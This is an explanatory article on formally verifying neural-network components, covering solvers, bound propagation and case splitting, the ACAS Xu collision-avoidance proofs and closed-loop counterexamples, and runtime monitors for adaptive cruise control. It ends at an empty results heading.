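# Formal verification of narrow AI systems in use, as a step toward broader guarantees

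## What can be proved about an AI component

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Hardware companies routinely use it on chip designs, and researchers have used it to verify substantial pieces of software, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. Its application to AI is more recent and usually concerns neural networks. A neural network is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in a list of numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs another list, such as a score for each turn an aircraft could make. The network is normally one component of a machine, with sensors supplying its input and ordinary software around it.

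Engineers have mostly tested neural networks by running them on many inputs and looking at the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so no set of tests covers it. Earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) observes that even this many tests cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points once the system uses a neural network. A proof covers the whole range of inputs at once by establishing a statement of the form "if the input lies in the set X, the output lies in the set Y".

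### Specifications, solvers, model checkers and monitors

A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics or logic, so that a computer can check whether it holds. "The drone must not fly too high" is too vague to check until it gives a limit, as in "at every moment the altitude is at most 120 metres".

A solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Given x ≥ 3, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 5, it can return x = 3 and y = 1. If the second constraint is changed to y ≥ 4, it returns "unsatisfiable". To search for a violation, a verifier gives the solver the network's arithmetic, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the requirement. Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the specification. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no violation exists. The yearly contest for verifiers follows the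 same convention, with each specification file describing what a counterexample would look like (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Model checking automatically explores every state that a model of a system can reach, to decide whether a property holds. A pedestrian crossing with one light for cars and one for walkers has four combinations of red and green. The model checker starts with both lights red, follows every switch that the control program allows, and checks whether both lights can be green at once. The result applies to the model, which experts usually write by hand, and a mistake in the model can hide a fault in the real code. *Specula* (2026), a project on automating such models, reports that AI-written ones often omit important behaviours and include states that the real program never reaches.

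A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system against a specification and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. On the drone, it would read the altimeter several times a second and start a descent whenever the reading passed 120 metres.

All these techniques appear in research on machine learning. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and sorts their methods into eight families, including solvers, model checking and runtime verification. The gaps it reports include scaling to large models and a shortage of real-world validation.

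### A network small enough to verify by hand

The nonlinear step in many networks is the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

The requirement is y ≤ 0.6.

If an engineer tests the network at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the largest output is 0.5 and all 101 tests pass. However, these tests can miss larger outputs between the tested inputs. For example, the engineer could add three more ReLUs to the network, in the combination 100 × [ReLU(x − 0.73) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.735) + ReLU(x − 0.74)]. This extra term is zero everywhere except between 0.73 and 0.74, where it rises to 0.5 and falls back to zero. The altered network gives the same outputs on all 101 tests, but it outputs 1 at x = 0.735.

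The way to attempt a proof that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output by passing limits on its input through each layer. In the original network, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting puts y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. Because 1 is above 0.6, these limits do not prove that y stays within 0.6. They do not reveal a violation either, because y could reach 1 only if the first ReLU had x = 1 while the second had x ≤ 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it does not track that both ReLUs receive the same x.

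Case splitting recovers it. The second ReLU changes its behaviour at x = 0.5, so the verifier treats the two sides separately:

| Part of the input range | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, hence at most 0.5 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | exactly 0.5 |

Every permitted x falls in one of the two rows, and y is at most 0.5 in both, so the requirement holds. A solver would search for an x with y > 0.6, reach a contradiction in each row and return "unsatisfiable". If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.4, the first row would have contained a counterexample, such as x = 0.45.

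In the second row, a verifier that went back to using only numerical limits would subtract the range 0 to 0.5 from the range 0.5 to 1, get an upper limit of 1 and fail again. It has to keep x as a symbol so that the x terms in x − (x − 0.5) cancel. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, built a verifier called ReluVal around this method. They illustrate it with a network that computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. Plain intervals give a range of −1 to 2, while symbolic intervals give the correct range of 0 to 1. In their experiments, symbolic intervals removed about 86 percent of the error in the output limits.

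When the symbolic method is not enough, ReluVal splits the input range into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. Splitting would also work on the toy network. If the upper half of the range is split into eight equal pieces, plain intervals give each piece an upper limit of 0.5625, which is below 0.6. The best current verifiers combine splitting with optimised linear bounds, which developed from the symbolic method.

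### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Plain intervals are sound because the true output always lies within the computed limits, but they are incomplete. On the toy network, they return "unknown" even though the requirement holds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this incompleteness is a limitation of the method itself. Exact case splitting on a ReLU network is both sound and complete. For safety, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness because it leads to false guarantees rather than wasted effort.

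A verification method that is sound in theory can be unsound when implemented, because the mathematics usually treats the numbers in a network as exact, while computers round them. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in their verifier, Reluplex, because exact arithmetic was too slow. They acknowledged that their checks on rounding error increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition have wrong answers on record, counting claimed counterexamples that a tool failed to supply. The winner, α,β-CROWN, has one, the fourth-place tool has 94, and an unfinished newcomer has 955. The main track held 3,373 problems, of which α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and has no wrong answers on record. Two people at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with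 an AI coding agent.

These counts probably understate the number of false proofs. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they run the claimed counterexample through the network and reject the "proved" verdict only if the counterexample is genuine. A false proof can therefore pass unnoticed if no other tool refutes it. Ladner and colleagues list a requirement for proof certificates as a longer-term goal. A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a small independent program can check. Until tools have to produce them, an uncertified "proved" verdict from a single tool is strong evidence but not quite a proof.

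### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting 0. Once the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, only a linear problem remains, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, which can double with each additional ReLU, so n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

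The toy network has two ReLUs but needed only two cases instead of four, because its input is never negative and the first ReLU is therefore always active. Bound propagation establishes this before any splitting starts. Practical verifiers depend heavily on eliminating cases in this way. With Reluplex, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often produced bounds tight enough to determine whether each of the others was active.

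No known method saves this much computation on every network, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding a solution is slow. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

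Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver chooses true or false for each variable to meet a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) represents one condition, because it equals 1 if any of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add up the results. The puzzle has a solution exactly when that sum can equal the number of conditions, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

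*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof of NP-completeness. One gap was that the proof relied on checking a proposed violating input quickly, which is possible only if the input is short enough to write down, but set no limit on the input's digits. Sälzer and Lange guess the state of each ReLU instead of the input, which leaves a linear problem with a solution of manageable length. They also proved that the question remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so using a shallow network does not avoid the difficulty.

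NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. However, the tools check only whether its label for one given picture stays the same after small changes to some or all of the pixels. Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes image networks based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the team that proposed them cut them down to two or three layers because the full design is so hard to verify.

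### The component and its surroundings

The requirement y ≤ 0.6 is an open-loop property, which constrains only a component's inputs and outputs. The owner of a machine usually wants a closed-loop property, which constrains how the component, the machine and the surroundings it acts on behave together over time. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses this distinction by writing "M ⊨ P" when the system M satisfies the property P, and "E, M ⊨ P" when a model E of the environment is included. For a controller, E closes the loop because the output changes the surroundings, and the changed surroundings determine the next input.

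The toy network can show how an open-loop proof can be correct even though the system the network controls fails. Suppose the network sets the inflow y to a tank whose water level is x, with x = 1 when the tank is full. Each minute the inflow raises the level by 0.1 × y and a drain lowers it by 0.1 × d, where d = 0.4. A half-full tank then receives an inflow of 0.5, gains 0.01 a minute, is full after 50 minutes and overflows.

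If the drain always removes at least 0.6 while there is water in the tank, the tank never overflows, because the proof caps the inflow y at 0.6 and so the level never rises. This guarantee about the whole system combines a guarantee about the component with an assumption about its surroundings. The assumption is more likely to fail, since leaves can block a drain and no analysis of the network will reveal it.

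The same model of the tank also gives a safety envelope, which is the set of actions proved safe in each state. The controller may choose any action in the envelope. With d = 0.6 and a level of 0.95, any inflow up to 1.1 is safe for the next minute. At a level of 1, the limit is 0.6. Zero inflow is always allowed, so the controller always has a safe choice. An unverified network could pick the inflow, as long as a simple program kept its choices inside the envelope.

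A proof made before deployment covers every run that its assumptions allow, but it relies on a model of the drain. A check during operation observes the real drain, though only for the current run. Engineers can use such a check to test the assumption on which the proof depends, for example by fitting a flow meter to the drain and adding a rule that stops the pump when the reading falls below 0.6. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* (2025) identified the lack of ground truth at run time as a weakness of monitors. If the flow meter sticks at 0.7, the monitor has nothing to compare the reading with.

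Closed-loop analysis also helps where nobody can write the open-loop requirement. For a camera network that detects pedestrians, a specification would have to define which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes such a specification as extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. It instead analyses the network inside the whole vehicle, where the requirement can concern something measurable, such as the distance between car and pedestrian. This requires a model of the surroundings, and the paper describes realistic models of city traffic as very hard to make. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling and formal specification as the first two of five main challenges.

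### What makes a system narrow

For verification, a system is narrow if it has few inputs, a stated task, stated operating conditions and a requirement that experts can write down. Operating conditions are the situations in which the designers intend the system to be used and in which the guarantee holds.

The number of inputs matters because the number of cases to check grows exponentially with it. Dividing each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can easily examine. Dividing each of the large image classifier's 150,528 pixel values the same way gives a number of boxes that is 150,529 digits long. The size of a network is a poorer guide to how hard it is to verify. In the 2026 competition, the collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, while a set of image-generating networks also has five inputs but as many as 68 million parameters.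 The main track includes both, though the questions about the generators confine each input to a small range.

Wang and colleagues use an invented requirement that an unmanned aircraft's steering angle must stay below 20 whenever the distance to an intruder is between 4 and 6 and the angle of approach is between 1 and 5. The meaning of this requirement is clear, though specialists might dispute whether 20 is the right figure.

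That agreement is missing for a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Such a model might be required not to help anyone cause harm, but its input can be almost any text, the same paragraph about a poison could help a nurse or a murderer, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. *Science of Safe AI* describes safety in chatbots as "less well-defined" than in robots and dependent on context. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, because these typically have no analytical form. People state safety requirements in ordinary language, and writing them in a formal language takes expertise. Language models can translate between the two, but according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, this leaves a gap in meaning that no one has closed. A verifier could therefore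 prove that a model satisfies the resulting formula even though the model still does what the original requirement was meant to forbid.

One strategy for reaching broader guarantees is to verify narrow systems first, then apply the resulting tools, specifications and experience to less narrow ones. It draws on an idea in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that engineers could combine guarantees about individual components into guarantees about a whole AI system, based on how the components connect.

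## Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft

One of the most popular test cases for neural-network verification is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Large commercial aircraft already carry an older system, TCAS, developed after midair collisions between airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a successor family, ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu takes in sensor readings about its own aircraft (the "ownship") and a nearby one (the "intruder"), and advises the ownship whether to turn.

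The developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. Certified aircraft hardware has limited memory, so they explored training neural networks to imitate the table. The networks take up less than 3 MB. According to Katz and colleagues, they sometimes outperform the table because their output varies continuously instead of jumping between entries.

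Seven quantities determine the advice: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each combination, which makes 45 networks with five inputs each. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50 and outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

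The networks are a research prototype. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reported that the FAA was exploring the 45-network design. The results of the analyses below hold only for the prototype, and the analyses do not establish whether equipment that meets the current ACAS Xu standard uses tables or networks.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

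Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations whose variables have upper and lower limits. Simplex starts with trial values that satisfy the equations, though some may lie outside their limits. It moves one of these values inside its limits and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If this pushes another variable outside its limits, simplex corrects that one next. It stops with a solution when every value is within its limits. It also stops when a value is outside its limits and no other variable has room to change in a way that would correct it, which proves that no solution exists.

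A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot handle it directly. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, p for its input and q for its output. At first, p and q can take unrelated values. Any mismatch between q and max(0, p) is added to the violations that the algorithm has to repair.

The toy network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, shows how this works. Suppose the solver searches for an input that gives an output of at least 0.45, starting from x = 0, where y = 0.

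1. The output y is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.45. Since y = q₁ − q₂, it also raises q₁ to 0.45.
2. The first ReLU is now wrong, because p₁ is still 0. The solver raises p₁ to 0.45.
3. Since p₁ = x, the solver sets x to 0.45. This makes p₂ = −0.05, so q₂ = 0 is correct.

All the constraints now hold, and the solver has found x = 0.45 without considering any separate cases.

If the solver searches for an output of at least 0.6 instead, repairs are not enough. The first ReLU is always active here, so y = x − q₂. Setting x to 0.6 gives the required output while q₂ is 0, but p₂ is now 0.1, so q₂ has to rise to 0.1. That lowers y to 0.5, and the solver has to raise x to 0.7, which makes p₂ = 0.2. After four such repairs, x has reached its limit of 1 and the second ReLU is still wrong. Reluplex eventually stops repairing this ReLU and splits the problem into the same two cases as in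 the previous section. Simplex alone can handle each case, and it finds no solution in either.

In their experiments, Katz and colleagues made Reluplex split on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. Reluplex also traces contradictions to the splits that caused them, so if one appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, Reluplex undoes the last three together.

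Reluplex outperformed the general-purpose solvers of the time. Katz and colleagues tested six tools on eight simple verification problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the general-purpose tools solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

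Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that the networks ought to have.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | In the same situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1 network, counterexamples on 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
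| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | The network gives a particular advisory in a particular region | Each proved on the one network tested |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timeout on the one network tested |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on the one network tested |

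The proofs on property 1 took 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, and all the completed checks together took about ten days. The small doubt about soundness described earlier also applies to these proofs, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic.

For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

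The requirement in property 2 was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. Even in a domain this narrow, experts had written a requirement that they didn't hold the system to, and they found out because the solver returned concrete violations. When a network satisfies a badly chosen requirement, there are no violations to expose the mistake.

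Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to choose the regions more systematically. They started with about 2.7 million inputs whose correct advisories were known, grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an advisory, and used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that advisory at every point in the region around each group. Reluplex proved this for 125 regions. For another 52, it proved only that the network never gave certain wrong advisories. They proposed using such results as contracts in a proof about a whole machine, with a runtime monitor to catch inputs outside the proved regions.

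### The same checks today

The yearly verification competition still uses these properties. It checks the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 problems in all. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These problems include property 7 and the four cases of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out.

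Most of the time limit was probably unnecessary. On the first 28 problems in the published timings, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds and Vibecheck between 3.3 and 5.0. The three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, which accounts for part of the improvement since 2017. But even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without case splitting, solved 92 of the problems.

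So for networks of this size, checking an open-loop property is now routine. The harder question is which properties would make the aircraft safe.

### Searching backwards from a collision

All ten properties concern a single run of a single network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the aircraft stay apart in closed-loop operation, where the ownship follows the advice second after second. They counted a system as unsafe if the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while they had also lost vertical separation.

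The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the networks operate. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A real system would also have to cope with noisy sensors, delays and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

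Bak and Tran added a step they call quantisation, which rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. All the states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. This avoids reasoning about ReLUs and works for networks of any size or design, provided they have few inputs.

The search starts from the collisions and goes backwards in time:

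1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion between two advisories are linear and can be run in reverse.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells that contain those earlier states. Discard every cell in which the networks would not have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
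4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If some state lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
5. Replay that path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. If they don't, make the grid finer and search again.

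Bak and Tran proved that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system. In practice, it found such collisions, usually within a minute.

The most troubling case is a tail chase. The ownship is flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the published starting values imply that the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both flew straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for almost a minute. These turns bring the ownship back into the intruder's path and cause a collision, with the aircraft 254 feet apart.

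Bak and Tran describe three other collisions. In the first, the system advises a turn almost as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to move clear. In the second, the ownship is fast, at 964 feet per second, and seems to collide only because the system keeps advising a right turn during the last few seconds. In the third, the intruder is flying at just 390 feet per second, so the failures are not confined to near-supersonic traffic. A few seconds before that collision, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its bearing value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

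They also checked how easily ordinary simulation would have found such cases. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the batch size used in earlier certification work. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained no collisions and would not have shown an engineer that the system was unsafe.

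### Why the proved properties missed the collisions

None of this contradicts what Reluplex proved. For example, Property 6 requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. Reluplex proved this for the network that operates when the aircraft are at the same altitude and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The same network gives the first bad advisory in the tail chase, with the intruder 54,500 feet away.

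The proof does not apply to the tail chase because the formal version of the property requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the ownship's, and in the tail chase the headings differ by only 17 degrees. The tail chase satisfies the property's other conditions, which cover distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet, a wide range of bearings and all the permitted speeds. A reader who saw only the English description would reasonably have concluded that this advisory was impossible.

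Property 3 has a different limitation, which is that it covers only encounters where a turn would come too late to prevent a near-collision. The intruder is directly ahead, approaching, and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the ownship flying at no less than 980 feet per second and the intruder at no less than 960. At those speeds the gap shrinks from 1,800 feet to 500 in at most 0.67 seconds, which is less than the time between two advisories. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, even a strong turn would move the ownship only a few feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network will advise a turn in these encounters, but preventing the near-collision depends on advice given much earlier, which the property doesn't cover.

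Extending the regions would close some of these gaps but would not guarantee safety. Whether a turn is safe depends on what the system will advise over the next minute, which depends on where the turn takes the aircraft. In the tail chase, no single advisory causes the collision. To rule it out with open-loop properties, engineers would need a set of requirements and a separate proof that any controller meeting them keeps the aircraft apart, and the ten properties came with no such proof.

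### Early networks and what to fix

A strong reply is that these were early networks, and that verification is meant to find their faults. Bak and Tran's counterexamples are specific enough to suggest repairs. Retraining the networks to operate at longer range would give slow aircraft more time to turn, and an additional "do not turn" advisory might also help them. Supplying the intruder's position as coordinates instead of an angle would remove the jump in the bearing. Retraining could introduce new faults elsewhere, but engineers could rerun the whole search after each change.

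Nobody expected the system to prevent every collision, since a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit the ownship will succeed whatever the advice. Developers of such systems therefore compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. By that measure, a system can be well worth having even if it occasionally causes a collision. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but it is statistical and doesn't support a guarantee that following the advice is safe, even against an intruder that flies straight.

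Closed-loop proofs succeeded under narrower conditions. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes on a large server, after checking 3.7 million cases. With the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, they proved it safe in about a minute. An earlier analysis of a simpler, related system at the same two speeds had taken 227 hours of processor time.

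The lower speed limit in these proofs, 1,000 feet per second, is about 680 miles per hour, which is faster than airliners cruise, and the proof fails when that limit drops to 950. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once per second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at more than 2,000 feet per second can cross the entire danger zone between checks. They say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but they did not do this.

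The proofs apply to the system with rounding, so the original networks could still behave differently between grid points. The simplest solution is to install the rounding step on the aircraft, so that the verified system is the one that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though usually with slightly worse performance. The resulting system would behave like a very large lookup table, similar to the one the networks were meant to replace, but would need only as much memory as the networks.

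## Adaptive cruise control: one proved rule for design and monitoring

The ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks came without a proof that a network satisfying them would keep two aircraft apart. For adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front, researchers have proved that following one rule about when the car may accelerate keeps the two vehicles apart. They use that rule either to verify a neural network before installation or to check the network's decisions while it drives. The neural controllers in this section are research prototypes that have driven only in simulation.

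*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) models a car approaching a slower one that keeps a constant speed on a straight lane. The controller receives the gap between the cars and the closing speed v, the rate at which the gap shrinks. It can accelerate at up to A or brake at up to B, and it makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The gap must stay above zero.

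### When the car may accelerate

Suppose the controller chooses full acceleration and does not act again for T seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by vT + AT²/2 and the closing speed rises to v + AT. If the controller then brakes fully, the gap shrinks by another (v + AT)²/(2B) before the closing speed reaches zero. Full acceleration is therefore safe if the gap exceeds

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

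With v = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, the three terms are 5, 0.25 and 12.1 metres, so the gap must exceed 17.35 metres. Setting A to zero gives the condition for holding the current speed, which is 15 metres. Full braking takes 10 metres. Together these figures describe the safety envelope at this closing speed:

| Gap | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| Above 17.35 m | Anything from full braking to full acceleration |
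| 15 to 17.35 m | Braking, constant speed or gentle acceleration |
| 10 to 15 m | Braking, which must be harder the smaller the gap |
| Below 10 m | None |

The same formula, with A replaced by the chosen acceleration, covers most of the actions in between, but it accepts some that lead to a collision. Suppose the gap is 0.11 metres, the closing speed is 1 m/s and the controller brakes at 4 m/s². Half a second later the gap is again 0.11 metres and the cars are moving apart, so the formula accepts the action, even though the cars touch after about a sixth of a second. The envelope that Teuber and colleagues use has an extra condition that rules this out. Someone writing the rule by hand could easily miss this case, but an attempted proof would fail until they dealt with it.

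### A proof with no time limit

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. An engineer writes the system as a short program. For cruise control, the controller picks any action in the envelope, the cars move according to their equations of motion for at most T seconds, and these two steps repeat any number of times. The goal is to prove that the gap is positive after every possible run. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks the proof, usually with guidance from a person.

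Since the number of repetitions has no limit, nobody can check them one by one. The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every repetition preserves. Here the invariant is that the gap is positive and exceeds the braking distance v²/(2B). *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) lists three things to prove: the starting conditions imply the invariant, one repetition preserves it, and the invariant implies the safety requirement.

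Most of the proof is in the second step. While the car brakes fully, the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so the gap remains larger. If the car accelerates, the rule above ensures that enough room remains. For example, half a second of full acceleration reduces a gap of 17.4 metres to 12.15 metres, which is still more than the new braking distance of 12.1 metres. Each repetition therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds for a trip of any length.

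Most closed-loop tools for neural networks instead compute the system's behaviour forward over a fixed time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines its systems over a fixed number of time steps. This suits a manoeuvre with a natural end, but a guarantee for cruise control should last the whole journey.

Someone has to find the envelope and the invariant before the proof can start. *CESAR* (2023) automates part of this work by computing the conditions under which each action is safe, for instance when a train may accelerate towards the end of its track. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to propose safe control strategies, to be translated later into formal constraints. The language model's errors matter less here than elsewhere, provided that a theorem prover checks the result.

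### Turning the proof into a monitor

The runtime monitor has to check each action before the car carries it out. A monitor that checked only whether the gap is positive would raise the alarm at the moment of collision. Checking whether the invariant still holds is also too late, because once it fails, even full braking may not prevent a crash.

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives such a check from the verified model. The theorem prover finds the conditions that the values before and after a decision must meet for the model to allow it. It then simplifies these conditions to a formula with only arithmetic and comparisons, which a car's computer can evaluate in every control cycle. For cruise control, the formula always accepts full braking, and it accepts any other acceleration if the gap condition for that acceleration holds.

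Suppose the gap is 12 metres, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the network outputs a command for full acceleration. The invariant still holds, since the braking distance is 10 metres. But after half a second of full acceleration, the gap would be 6.75 metres and the braking distance 12.1 metres. The command therefore fails the formula's check, and the car brakes instead.

Mitsch and Platzer call this a controller monitor and add two others. A model monitor compares successive sensor readings with the equations of motion. If the gap shrinks faster than the equations allow, perhaps because the car in front is braking, the proof no longer applies and the monitor triggers the fallback. By then the car may already be in danger, so a prediction monitor checks in advance whether a disturbance up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. If the disturbance has no known limit, the fallback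 is only a best effort.

### Proving the network in advance

The monitor's formula is an open-loop property because it constrains only the controller's inputs and outputs. VerSAILLE, a method introduced by Teuber and colleagues, therefore passes the formula to a neural-network verifier. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network output an action that violates the formula.

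If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", the closed-loop guarantee follows. The car starts inside the invariant, the network chooses an action in the envelope, and the earlier proof shows that every such action keeps the car inside the invariant. The same argument applies to every later decision. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the car's motion, and engineers who retrain the network can reuse the proof of the envelope.

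Ordinary verifiers cannot answer this query, because they accept only linear constraints in a simple arrangement, whereas the cruise-control rule contains squares and several alternative cases. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to bridge the gap:

1. Enclose each curve between straight lines. For v between 10 and 12, for example, v² lies between 22v − 121 and 22v − 120.
2. Divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, and list the outputs that would violate the rule in each region.
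3. Run an existing verifier on each region. The straight lines can only add possible violations, so if the verifier finds none, the original rule holds.
4. If the verifier finds a violation, check whether it is real. Near the violating input, the network acts as a single linear function. An exact solver can then test the original curved constraints on that function, which is much easier than testing them on the whole network.

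The second step keeps the number of queries from exploding. On one of the aircraft problems described below, writing out every combination of cases could produce 39 trillion queries, and Mosaic needed about 19,000. The fourth step makes the method complete. Without it, many results would be false violations caused by the straight lines.

### Results for cruise control

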